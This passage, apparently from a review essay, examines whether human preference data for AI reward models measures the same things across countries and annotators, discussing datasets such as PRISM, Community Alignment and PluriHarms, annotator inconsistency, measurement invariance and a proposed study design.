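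Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a wider choice of responses changes what a model can learn. They used prompts from PRISM, which *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes as 8,011 live conversations that 1,500 participants from 75 countries had with 21 language models. A GPT-4o judge labelled the responses, always preferring the more traditional one, and they tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the labels. The same judge then compared the tuned model's responses with the original model's. With one common tuning method, the judge preferred the tuned model's responses 49% of the time after training on independent responses from one model, 56% after training on PRISM's own responses, and 81% after training on responses generated to differ. Disagreement among annotators can't explain the weak results, because a single judge with a fixed preference supplied all the labels.

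Generated contrasts can be artificial, though. One prompt in the study asks for a letter to a friend after a long silence. The version meant to express survival values describes a world that can feel "unforgiving and overwhelming". A person could reject that version as an odd way to greet a friend, whatever their values.

### Enough people judging the same comparisons

Zhang and colleagues collected two samples of human judgments that are easy to confuse. For the earlier one, a survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose among four responses to each. For most prompts, two responses represented opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was Llama-3.3-70B's default answer. Professional translators translated the prompts and responses, except for a few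 prompts that would not have made sense in other countries.

This survey comes close to what the annotator design needs. About 3,000 people in each country judged 20 of the 60 prompts each, so each prompt received about 1,000 judgments per country. For any two prompts, about 320 people in each country judged both, which is enough for a rough estimate of how choices on the two prompts correlate.

Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 1 for secular-rational (or self-expression), 0.5 for balanced and 0 for the opposite value, then averaged each person's scores instead of fitting a factor model. People's averages varied widely within every country. The 21 language models, answering the same prompts in English, nearly all scored high on both the secular-rational and self-expression dimensions. Only 41% of the human scores were at least as high as the models' lowest scores on both dimensions.

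Some of that variety is probably chance. The main analysis left out every choice of the default response, which participants picked 35% of the time in India and 61% in the United States. If about seven of an American's 20 prompts concerned a given dimension, fewer than three scored choices would remain on average. Over three choices, the average score of someone who picked at random among the other three responses would have a standard deviation of about 0.24. If the models' lowest scores were at the midpoint of both scales, about 40% of such random choosers would fall in the region that contained 41% of the human scores. People may well differ as much as Zhang and colleagues believe, but the evidence has to come from correlations between choices, because a person who really prefers traditional responses should choose them consistently across prompts.

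Scores were distributed similarly in all five countries, even though the two dimensions come from a factor analysis of survey answers that vary strongly between countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the everyday prompts may be the reason. The original survey asked about God, abortion and national pride, whereas a request for a wedding toast gives people little occasion to express their differences on such topics.

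#### How much overlap the open datasets have

The later sample is the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. (Eldagla and colleagues, who fitted their model to part of it, give the number of participants as 15,000, but that is the size of the survey.) Zhang and colleagues report that at least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. It is the first open dataset of general preferences in which this many annotators judged the same sets, so it matters whether the annotators who share a set come from different countries.

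Annotators from different countries mostly did not judge the same language version of a prompt. Llama-3.3-70B generated the 1,146 shared opening prompts in English, and professional translators translated them into the other four languages. The count of 2,582 exceeds 1,146, so it must treat each language version separately. There are 1,146 × 5 = 5,730 versions, and 62,295 conversations open with one of them, or about 11 per version. Annotators in France, Italy and Brazil worked in their national languages, so nearly all 11 judgments of a French version come from France. Only the English versions can have judgments from more than one country, because annotators in India worked in either Hindi or English.

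The responses probably differ between languages too. According to the dataset's documentation, the model sometimes translated the label "Response" into the prompt's language, which suggests that it wrote new responses for each version. If so, an Italian and a Brazilian annotator who saw the same prompt would have compared different responses.

Even if the versions matched, 11 judgments per country would be far too few. For an evenly split choice between two responses, the standard error of the difference in log-odds between two countries would be about 0.85, so a test would miss a shift as large as 1.5 more often than not. Correlations between choices on different prompts are even harder to estimate, because an average annotator judged only about 17 of the 1,146 shared prompts. If Brazil's 703 annotators received prompts at random, the expected number who judged both prompts in any given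 pair is 0.15. Researchers could still fit a low-rank model, which pools information across comparisons through the embedding, but they could not check its loadings against estimates from the choices alone.

PRISM has even less overlap because participants mostly wrote their own prompts. By Zhang and colleagues' count, each prompt has one annotator. The 1,500 participants average 20 per country across 75 countries, but the average is lower outside Britain and the United States, where PRISM has large census-matched samples. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents another multi-country preference dataset, describes PRISM's samples from individual countries as too small for training country-specific models.

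| | Survey | Community Alignment | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15,000 in 5 countries | 3,603 in 5 countries | 1,500 in 75 countries |
| Choices per person | 20 | 67 (median) | 19 (median) |
| Judgments of each shared prompt | About 1,000 per country | About 11 per language version | 1 |
| People who judged a given pair of prompts | About 320 per country | About 0.15 in Brazil | At most 1 |

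The datasets' topics also limit the test. PRISM asked people to discuss contentious matters, on which populations are likely to disagree, but its annotators did not rate the same comparisons. Community Alignment has some comparisons rated by more than one annotator, but the instructions for generating its shared prompts excluded politics, human rights, and mental and emotional health. It may therefore have few comparisons between, for example, a response that comforts someone who has lost a job and one that gives them advice.

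Recruitment can also make populations look more alike than they are. All annotators for Community Alignment had to know some English, because they had to read the task instructions and explain some of their choices in it. Zhang and colleagues warn that the preferences may not represent people who don't speak English. Those people may also differ most from Americans in how they interpret "the better response".

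### What a dataset can measure and what annotators express

Researchers can check the variety of a dataset's comparisons before they pay any annotators. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measurable preferences, which are the ways the two responses in a dataset's comparisons differ, from expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict people's choices. If no comparison pairs a religious response with a secular one, the dataset cannot measure annotators' preference between them, however strong it is.

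Their method starts with the embedding difference for each comparison, taken from a general text-embedding model rather than a reward model. A sparse autoencoder with 32 features represents each difference using about four of them. A feature's value is positive when the first response has more of the quality and negative when the second does. A language model then describes what distinguishes the responses in five comparisons with high values, for example "uses emojis". To test the description, another model uses it to label 300 other comparisons, and Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if the labels correlate significantly with its values.

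The steps so far don't use human choices. Movva and colleagues then find the expressed preferences by predicting those choices from each feature, using a logistic regression that controls for the difference in length. Across seven datasets, the features achieved an average of about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. The share was only 30% for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, so a short list of features can miss much of what annotators respond to.

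PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the responses annotators choose between matter. Annotators in both received the same instruction to talk about something that reflects their values. In PRISM, the responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, they differed more in content, such as practical steps versus advice on mindset. Movva and colleagues attribute this difference to how each dataset's responses were generated. A factor analysis of the two datasets would probably find different factors even if the same people had made both sets of choices.

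Expressed preferences often conflict between datasets. In Anthropic's data, a response that engages with a violent or illegal request is 14 percentage points less likely to win. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowers the chance of winning by 31 points. Reddit users favour jokes, which annotators in Anthropic's data reject. These conflicts are a good reason to be cautious about mixing datasets, but they are weak evidence that the annotator populations differ, because the prompts, responses and instructions also differ.

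An expressed preference can also have little to do with values. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise environmental sustainability are 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. These digressions are a side effect of asking a model for diverse values. A comparison meant to measure concern for the environment may therefore measure how much people dislike digressions. If populations differ in that dislike, the result would look like a difference in values.

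Movva and colleagues also looked for disagreement between annotators in Community Alignment. They gave each annotator a separate coefficient for a feature and estimated the mean and standard deviation of these coefficients. In the annotator design, the mean contributes to the intercepts, and the standard deviation shows whether there is a factor to find. The largest standard deviation was 0.42, for using paragraphs instead of bulleted lists, and the next largest was 0.22. The mean for paragraphs was −0.37, so most annotators prefer lists, but an estimated 18% prefer paragraphs. The clearest factor in these data may therefore concern formatting, which a study of values would need to hold constant.

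Some coefficients differed significantly between countries, including those for unstructured prose, sustainability, and responses that promote "traditional, cautious, authority-respecting choices". That last result seems to conflict with the survey, where traditional values did not separate the countries. But a small p-value in a large dataset can reflect a small difference, and the two samples are not comparable. Movva and colleagues removed all non-English text, so their comparison should mostly be between Americans and Indians who worked in English. A difference in average coefficients can also arise from different wishes, different loadings or shifted intercepts, so it cannot show whether invariance holds.

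### A data design for the test

This kind of study has no established design. The numbers below follow from power calculations and from the problems in the existing data, assuming two populations that speak different languages.

| Part | Amount |
|---|---|
| Shared comparisons | 60, with 15 for each of four intended factors |
| Repeated comparisons | 12 of the 60, judged again after several days |
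| Annotators | 1,600 per population |
| Bilingual annotators | 200, who judge selected comparisons in both languages |

The choice of factors should draw on both populations, because a quality that matters only in B will otherwise never appear in the responses. Before their survey, Zhang and colleagues ran a preliminary study in which about 200 people in each country judged ten sets of responses, described what they would have preferred if none suited them, and wrote their own ideal responses to four more prompts. Researchers could code such answers separately for A and B and keep every quality that comes up often in either.

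They would then generate several hundred candidate comparisons, instructing the model to vary one quality and keep length, format and relevance constant. Movva and colleagues' method can show whether the responses differ in the intended way. On average, 19.6 of its 32 autoencoder features received a description that passed the check, compared with 4.9 of 32 principal components. People from both populations should also read the candidates, since a contrast that is clear in an embedding can still sound contrived.

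Researchers can use a pilot to remove comparisons with an obvious winner, because a choice that splits 90 to 10 gives only 36% as much information about a shift in log-odds as one that splits evenly. They should drop a comparison only if it is lopsided in the same direction in both populations. Keeping only comparisons that split evenly in both would select for the invariance they want to test.

Translators should translate finished responses, as in the survey, so that both populations judge the same content. Half the participants in India saw the survey in Hindi and half in English, which helps separate language from country. Comparing Indians who read English with Americans changes the country but keeps the language, and comparing the two Indian groups does the reverse. But participants chose their language, so the two Indian groups may also differ in education or region. Bilingual annotators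 avoid that problem because each person judges the same comparison in both languages. If 32% of choices change when a comparison is simply repeated, 200 people can measure the difference between the two versions with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to check the comparisons that the main test flags.

Agreement between languages is informative only when compared with agreement within each language. In *Swiss4Arg* (2026), an example from another field, 12 annotators marked claims and premises in parallel Swiss voting brochures. French and German annotators agreed with each other about as well as annotators of the same language did. The Italian results looked less consistent, mainly because one annotator used the label "claim" more often than the others. When each language has only a few annotators, one person's labeling habits can look like a cultural difference.

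Repeated comparisons also let researchers check whether people in B change their answers more often. Such inconsistency would make the loadings look smaller in B even if the comparisons measured the same thing there.

The number of annotators needed depends on how small a shift the study should detect. Suppose researchers test all 60 comparisons and divide the 5% error rate among them. With 500 annotators per population, they would detect a shift of 0.5 in log-odds about 73% of the time, and with 800 about 95% of the time. A shift of 0.3 would require around 2,000. These figures are minimums because they assume evenly split choices and a known factor difference. Researchers use half of each population to explore the factors and the other half to confirm them, so to have 800 annotators for confirmation they must recruit 1,600 from each population. If everyone judges 60 comparisons and repeats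 12, the two populations would make about 230,000 choices in total, nearly as many as Community Alignment contains.

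## Telling different meanings from different values, rating habits and unstable answers

A well-designed study can show that two populations judge the same comparisons differently without showing why. Suppose annotators in country A pick the comforting response to the message about the lost job 20% of the time, and annotators in B pick it 35% of the time. The two populations may hold different values or understand "helpful" differently. But half the annotators in B may also be choosing at random, which alone would raise 20% to 35%. If the annotators had rated the responses on a scale instead, those in B might also use the upper end more often.

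### What each cause leaves in the factor model

| Cause | Where it appears in the simplest case | What it can look like instead |
|---|---|---|
| Different values | Factor means | Shifted intercepts, if everyone within a population agrees |
| Different meanings | Loadings, or the pattern of factors | Shifted intercepts, or different factor means |
| Different rating habits | Intercepts or thresholds | Different factor means, or larger loadings |
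| Unstable answers | Residual variances | Smaller loadings and intercepts nearer zero, in two-option choices |

Differences in meaning are the hardest to detect. In the earlier example with three comparisons, people in B gave warmth an average weight 0.5 higher than people in A, and the log-odds rose by 1, 0 and 0.5. Now suppose both populations want the same amount of warmth, but people in B give it 0.5 more weight when judging what counts as "helpful". Each comparison's log-odds still shift by 0.5 times its difference in warmth, so they rise by the same 1, 0 and 0.5. Scalar invariance holds, and the model attributes the whole gap to the factor mean. When annotators answer only one question, a difference in meaning breaks invariance only if it is larger in some comparisons than in others, for example if people in B count comfort as help in messages about illness but not in messages about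 work.

Rating habits can also be mistaken for differences other than a higher factor mean. If people in B prefer the ends of the scale, so that every rating lies twice as far from the midpoint, all the loadings double, and B looks like a population with more varied opinions. Strictness can also depend on the criterion. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) gives the example of an annotator with a legal background, who may apply compliance criteria more strictly than a colleague from marketing but judge performance criteria the same way. Such a habit shifts only some intercepts, just as an uneven difference in meaning does.

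Random answers pull every comparison towards an even split. If half the people in B choose at random and the rest choose as people in A do, a response that wins 88% of the time in A wins 69% of the time in B. Weaker preferences have the same effect, and they tend to be less stable. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same response again in 73.9% of comparisons where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

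### How often annotators contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two existing datasets, PRISM's scored conversations and the harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In *PluriHarms*, 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used an embedding model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more, which is about one standard deviation of the differences within annotators. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

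The PluriHarms figure overstates the instability. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected four of those pairs to get different ratings, for instance because one prompt asked for more graphic detail. By the coding in their appendix, annotators rated the worse prompt as worse, as expected, in about 106 of the cases with large differences.

The three pairs that made the same request in different words are a better test. Annotators' two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these observations and by more than 30 in 16.7%. Two requests for ways around a nuclear reactor's safety controls received average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted ratings across the whole group, much as a change in intercept would. Two questions about finding weaknesses in an app averaged 48.2 and 49.3, but 22% of annotators scored them more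 than 30 points apart, which looks more like residual variance.

The PRISM figure depends on which pairs are counted. In a robustness check with 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues found that 54.9% were inconsistent. The larger pool probably includes different responses to the same prompt, which an annotator has good reason to score differently.

They then examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had scored exactly the same prompt and response from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted these cases by hand:

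| Kind of answer | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no preference to report | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the annotator forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the annotator misreads the task or the response | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
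| Genuine preference that has not settled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the percentages don't estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. They also report that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes. This result partly follows from their method, because they used the type of content to help sort the cases.

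#### Do unstable annotators change the majority's verdict?

To study the effects of unstable answers, Ghafouri and colleagues computed an inconsistency ratio for each annotator in PluriHarms. They divided the variance of all of a person's ratings on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings. Annotators with above-median ratios rated prompts as 13.2 points less harmful, on average, than the others did. From this they conclude that instability is not neutral noise.

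But the ratio is a doubtful measure of instability, because it compares ratings of different prompts. Li and colleagues had a language model write variants of each request at 11 levels of harm, so prompts on one theme differ in how harmful they are. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild requests from severe ones would also get a high ratio.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out high-inconsistency annotators flips the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. Their simulation repeatedly drew five annotators for each of 150 prompts. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the consistent half changed 17 labels (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. The published figure matches only the sum of these two counts, so the correct share for removing inconsistent annotators appears to be 11.3%. Removing a random half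 would probably change some labels too.

In the PluriHarms analysis, demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio across annotators. Those traits did not include country, so populations from different countries could still differ in stability.

### Why consistency checks miss differences in meaning

Ghafouri and colleagues describe four consistency checks. Researchers can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the responses, or compare a person's answers to different items about the same value. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can pass all four. In the factor model, repeating an item helps estimate its residual variance but cannot show whether the loadings or intercepts match those of another population.

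The affordable checks miss differences in meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items adds 5–10% to the cost of a dataset. Tests for differential item functioning and interviews with 10 to 20 annotators belong to their most thorough level, which adds at least 50% to the cost.

They also answer several objections, including that a better noise model, with separate parameters for each annotator, might account for the inconsistencies. They reply that one noise model would still treat an answer with no preference behind it like an answer that depends on the wording. The objection has some force for random answers, since a model can give erratic annotators a larger error variance. It has much less force for differences in meaning, because a consistent difference in meaning fits an ordinary model perfectly and leaves no noise to account for.

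Averaging over a large dataset removes only errors that point in different directions. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, so carelessness may not be the main cause. They concede that human feedback may become less important as developers use automatically checkable rewards, and that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across datasets or how much they harm the trained models.

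### How strongly groups respond to severity

In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) use "responsiveness to severity" to mean how strongly a group's harm scores for images rise with the images' severity by some outside standard. They analysed scores from 0 to 4 for AI-generated images, given by raters from 30 groups defined by ethnicity, age and gender. Their main standard was a set of safe-or-unsafe labels from trained raters who followed written guidelines.

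They measure responsiveness in two ways. Weighted recall area is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe image received a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Monotonic precision area measures whether the share of unsafe images rises with each step up the scale. If 30% of the images that a group scored 2 are unsafe, and so are 30% of those it scored 3, the step from 2 to 3 carries no information about severity as the guidelines define it.

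Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision but separated unsafe from safe images about as well as the others. On sexual images, for example, monotonic precision was 0.45 for White raters and 0.34 for Latinx raters, while weighted recall was 0.64 and 0.62. When Mishra and colleagues used the other crowd raters' judgments as the standard, groups of Black raters had the lowest values on both measures, which they had not had when the standard was the guidelines. Low responsiveness therefore means that a group departs from a particular standard, which may reflect other people's idea of harm.

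In the response design, severity is the factor, images are the units, and each group's score is an indicator. Weighted recall resembles a loading. Across groups, it correlated above 0.7 with the discrimination parameter of an item response model, which measures how sharply scores rise with severity. But when Mishra and colleagues simulated 30 raters judging 1,000 items, weighted recall also fell after a change in thresholds, in which the raters moved some of their scores down the scale without perceiving the items any differently. Monotonic precision hardly changed in this simulation, but it dropped in another where raters gave zero to most items and random higher scores to the severe ones.

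Unstable answers can also lower both measures. Mishra and colleagues print every score for one image, which has 35 ratings for the 30 groups, so a group's score is often a single person's rating. They list rival explanations for each pattern, including a preference for certain parts of the scale and a real difference in perceived severity. They acknowledge that no purely quantitative method can explain why groups differ, and recommend adding qualitative research.

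### Finding the cause of a failed test

#### Drawing the possible causes

Sterner (2025), in *On the Investigation of Measurement Invariance*, treats non-invariance as a causal question. Researchers draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, including everything besides the factor that they think might influence the answers. If an invariance test comparing two regions fails, the diagram can show whether region affects the answers directly or only through something else, such as age.

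Sterner simulated answers from 500 people in each of two regions. The loadings rose with age, and people in one region were on average half a standard deviation older, but region had no effect of its own. The usual test still rejected equal loadings between the regions (p = 0.003), so a researcher might have looked for a cultural explanation when the difference came from age.

Sterner then used moderated non-linear factor analysis, which lets each loading depend on several traits at once:

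λ_i = λ₀ + d_region · region_i + d_age · age_i

Here λ₀ is the baseline loading, and the two d terms measure how much region and age change it for person i. For the four items with age-dependent loadings, the estimated effects of age were between 0.27 and 0.35, close to the true value of 0.3, and the effects of region were near zero. When Sterner applied the method to real answers about moral obligations to strangers, some intercepts still differed by region even with age in the model.

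For preference data, the diagram could include age, education, experience with AI assistants and the language of the instructions. If experience accounts for the difference between A and B, researchers should look at how experienced annotators read the task before they consider national culture. However, the method can only adjust for measured causes. A tendency to agree with every statement is unobserved and would need its own factor. Adjusting for the wrong variable, such as a joint effect of two others, can also create a false association.

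#### Asking annotators what they mean

Statistics can show where raters differ, but people have to interpret the difference. *Rating the Raters* (2026) adds a term to a measurement model for each combination of rater and item, which shows where a rater is unusually strict or lenient. The researchers compared language models with human raters of hate speech and then read the largest disagreements. The models seemed to interpret severe items more literally than the humans did, while applying the overall label "hate speech" more broadly.

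Annotators can often explain how they interpreted an item. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, analysed 5,372 comments from people who had rated the safety of 1,000 AI-generated images. In an image generated from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", some annotators saw a man covered in blood, while another pointed out that the description called it paint. These people may share a view of violence and differ only in what they saw. Others counted distorted faces and poor image quality as harmful, which suggests that they understood "harm" more broadly than the guidelines define it.

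Optional comments are an uneven sample, since a third of the 637 annotators left none. Interviews can reach annotators who don't leave comments. *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (2024) cites interviews about gang-related tweets, which showed that annotators from the communities under discussion relied more on lived experience than graduate students did.

#### Fixing the scale and the wording

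Anchoring examples help identify rating habits. If population A rates a response 4 and a fixed example 3, while B rates them 5 and 4, a habit of rating one point higher in B would explain both gaps. This assumes that both populations see the example the same way. Li and colleagues told participants that a question about the weather in Seattle should score 0 and a request for help with child trafficking should score 100. Almost everyone would agree about both, so the examples set the ends of the scale but give little help in comparing ratings near the middle, where participants disagreed most.

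Back-translation checks the wording of the question. One translator puts it into B's language, and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back. If "helpful" comes back as "useful", the wording is a likely cause of the difference in answers. Even if it comes back as "helpful", people in the two countries may use the word differently, so bilingual annotators and interviews are still needed.

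Researchers could also ask more than one question about each comparison. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) supports this idea with data from another task. Where annotators had rated intensity, its authors could separate disagreement about whether an emotion was present from disagreement about how strong it was. A similar design for preferences, which has yet to be tested, might ask which response is warmer, which one the annotator would rather receive, and which is more helpful:

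| Which is warmer? | Which would you rather receive? | Which is more helpful? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | A and B agree | A and B differ | They understand "helpful" differently |
| A and B agree | A and B differ | A and B differ | They want different things |
| A and B differ | Either | Either | They see different qualities in the responses, or understand "warm" differently |

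The extra questions would separate the two explanations that produced the same log-odds of 1, 0 and 0.5. They assume that people understand "would rather receive" in the same way, which is more plausible than assuming this for "helpful".

### When to personalise and when to rewrite the question

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by people's beliefs and experience from disagreement that clearer instructions can remove. The advice to personalise for different values but rewrite the question for different meanings rests on a similar distinction, and it works well in clear cases. If annotators disagree because nobody told them whether to check facts, the developer should tell them. When annotators understand the task but some want shorter answers, no single answer length will suit everyone.

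But better questions have limits. The benchmark *Omni-Reward* (2025) replaces broad terms such as "helpfulness" with a written criterion for each comparison. Its makers discarded 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because annotators could not agree on the better output. The annotators were a small group of PhD students, so a more varied population might have disagreed more often. *A Decomposition-Based Approach for Evaluating and Analyzing Inter-Annotator Disagreement* (2022) describes a similar limit in labelling news stories. A formal definition could settle whether a passing reference to an event counts as part of the plot, but not how annotators understood the word "rebranding" in a particular sentence.

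*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators often disagree because a prompt is ambiguous and each response answers a different valid reading of it. In those cases, the assistant could ask which reading the user intended, since personalising the reward model would not reveal it.

The advice is hardest to apply when values determine the meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpfulness" involves trade-offs that people weigh according to their values. Someone may read it as "emotionally supportive" because they believe people in distress are owed support. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) likewise describes how ambiguous language can lead groups to interpret the same text in systematically different ways. If a developer redefines "helpful" as "factually informative", annotators will agree more, but the developer will have settled the disagreement in favour of one side. Wang and colleagues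 found this effect in their task, where the guidelines influenced both which images annotators flagged and the moral reasons they gave.

Researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions from the PluriHarms ratings. Li and colleagues treat disagreement as evidence of different values and find that personalised models predict people's ratings better. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to unstable answers. The gain from personalisation doesn't show whether people differ in their values or their rating habits, because a personalised model also predicts better when someone simply rates everything 20 points higher than others. Annotators' traits are also weak evidence. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues included interactions between traits. An effect of education on harm ratings could come from different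 values, a different idea of harm or a different use of the scale.

A difference in meaning can also be a reason to personalise. If people in B use "helpful" to describe practical advice, a user there who asks for a helpful answer probably wants practical advice, and an assistant that uses A's meaning will misunderstand the request. A real difference in values doesn't always justify personalisation, because answering a dangerous request could hurt other people even if the user sees no harm in it.

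Developers can at least check what a new question has changed by putting the old and new versions to the same annotators and also asking which response each person would rather receive. If the populations agree more on the new question, and their answers to it predict those choices at least as well as their old answers did, the old wording probably caused the extra disagreement. If they agree more but the new answers predict the choices of people in B less well, the rewrite has probably removed something that people in B value.

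## What studies have found about shared preference structure

No published study has tested a reward model's embeddings for invariance across annotator populations, so the evidence is indirect. The closest studies look for differences between individual annotators. Others compare countries or demographic groups, but mostly with methods that can't separate what people want from how they interpret the question.

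### Individual annotators in a reward model

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, comes closest to the annotator design. It gives every annotator the same reward directions V and splits their weights into a population average w̄ and a personal deviation δ_u. If Δ is the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the method minimises

−average log σ( Δ · V(w̄ + δ_u) ) + λ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ · average ‖V δ_u‖²

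Here λ_pop and λ_δ are penalty strengths, not loadings. The last term keeps each annotator's direction close to the population's unless their choices are strong enough evidence of a difference. After fitting the model, researchers can set every δ_u to zero and measure how well it still predicts held-out choices.

Eldagla and colleagues fitted the model to 200 annotators from Community Alignment who worked in English, with a median of 225 response pairs each. They also used 1,029 annotators from PRISM, with a median of 15 held-out pairs each. In Community Alignment, the existing reward model that supplied the embeddings predicted 64.0% of held-out pairs, and the new method predicted 3.0 percentage points more. The whole gain came from the population direction, while the personal deviations contributed −0.07 points, well within the standard deviation of 0.19 points between fits.

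Removing the penalty made no difference, so it does not explain this result. Keeping only the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs also made no difference. Eldagla and colleagues then fitted V and w̄ to 140 annotators and estimated deviations for 60 new ones. The population direction alone predicted 66.6% of the new annotators' choices. Adapting it to each person lowered accuracy to 65.4% with five pairs and 66.1% with 50.

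LoRe's published results suggested that personal weights help a lot. But after Eldagla and colleagues fixed a formatting error in its code, LoRe scored 3.2 points below the existing reward model on the same Community Alignment data. It correctly predicted annotators' choices on 99.5% of training pairs but only 61% of held-out pairs, so it had mostly memorised the training choices.

#### How strong a difference the method could find

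A method that finds no personal preferences may be unable to detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on 60 simulated annotators whose differing preferences they had set. These annotators disagreed about 37% of the response pairs. A single direction fitted to everyone predicted 52% of choices, while a separate direction fitted to each annotator predicted 91%. But the method matched only about half of the annotators to their own true direction rather than someone else's.

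A second control added an artificial preference to PRISM's real embeddings, pointing one way for half the annotators and the opposite way for the rest. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with 15 pairs per person. But even the weaker of the two planted signals reported was half as long as a typical embedding difference. If such a difference were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its component along each dimension would be 1/64 of its length, and the planted signal would be about 32 times larger than that component. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, but the control still mainly shows that the method can detect strong, opposed preferences.

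A rough calculation suggests how strong a personal factor the Community Alignment result can rule out. Suppose the average annotator's log-odds vary across comparisons with a standard deviation of 0.95. A model using only those averages would predict about 67% of choices, roughly what the method achieved. Suppose also that one factor shifts individuals' log-odds by 0.2 on a typical comparison. A model given the right direction could estimate about half of this factor's variance from 135 training pairs per person (60% of 225), and personal terms would add about 0.2 points of accuracy, which is similar to the variation between fits. A factor that shifted log-odds by 0.4 would add about 1.3 points, which would probably have been detectable in the study. Strong personal factors therefore seem unlikely in these data, but weaker ones could exist, as Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge.

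#### Why the result doesn't establish invariance

Invariance concerns differences between populations, and populations can differ even when the people within each one don't differ much, as in the example of the formal and informal words for "you". A study whose annotators all worked in English can't detect this kind of difference between language communities.

PRISM covers 75 countries, so a large national difference could show up in its annotators' personal deviations. But the method estimates each deviation from one person's few pairs, without pooling data from people in the same country, who may deviate in the same way. Estimating one deviation per country would be a more powerful test. PRISM's responses may also be too similar to reveal disagreements about values, as Zhang and colleagues found.

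Weak variation between people also makes loadings hard to estimate, so a test of metric invariance is unlikely to detect differences in them. With loadings of 0.2 in country A, the underlying responses to two comparisons correlate at only about 0.01. If one loading had the opposite sign in country B, the correlation there would be about −0.01, and even 1,000 annotators per country would be too few to detect the change. Many comparisons per annotator would help, but smaller differences in loadings would still go unnoticed. The result of Eldagla and colleagues therefore bears on whether there is enough factor variance to test configural and metric invariance.

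The study also compares average preferences, to a limited extent. Scores from the population directions fitted to PRISM and Community Alignment correlated at 0.61, while scores from directions fitted to two halves of the Community Alignment annotators correlated at 0.92. On held-out pairs from Community Alignment, the PRISM direction was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the dataset's own direction. The average preferences in the two datasets clearly differ, but the prompts and responses differ too, so the gap doesn't show that the annotator populations want different things.

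Naming the directions doesn't solve this problem. The Community Alignment direction had cosines of only 0.03 to 0.08 with most of the eleven named concepts. A concept's direction also depends on which language model wrote the example texts, so Eldagla and colleagues repeated the analysis with examples from a second model. "Diversity" was then no longer distinguishable from a random direction. The preference directions of two populations could therefore appear to match different concepts only because of the text used to define those concepts.

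### The form of individual differences

Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, asks how people's judgments differ rather than how much. The study reanalyses ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters, who judged faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. It also uses two further datasets, one with ratings of smells and one with ratings of images by students in Japan and China. A neural network places each person in a four-dimensional space on the basis of a few judgments, often 10 to 20, and then predicts that person's other judgments. Higashi compares four models, each allowing more individual differences than the one before:

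| Model | How people can differ | Nearest counterpart in a factor model |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | Not at all | No factor variance |
| D1 | In how much each shared dimension matters, but not in which end they prefer | Weights that vary but keep their sign |
| D2 | In any linear way, including preferring the opposite end | Weights of either sign |
| D3 | Also in a personal offset for each face, artwork or other item | An intercept shift for one person on one item |

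Like invariance testing, the comparison tests whether relaxing a restriction improves the model, but the restrictions apply to individuals rather than groups. Two people with opposite weights on warmth don't violate measurement invariance, because their weights are different values of the same factor.

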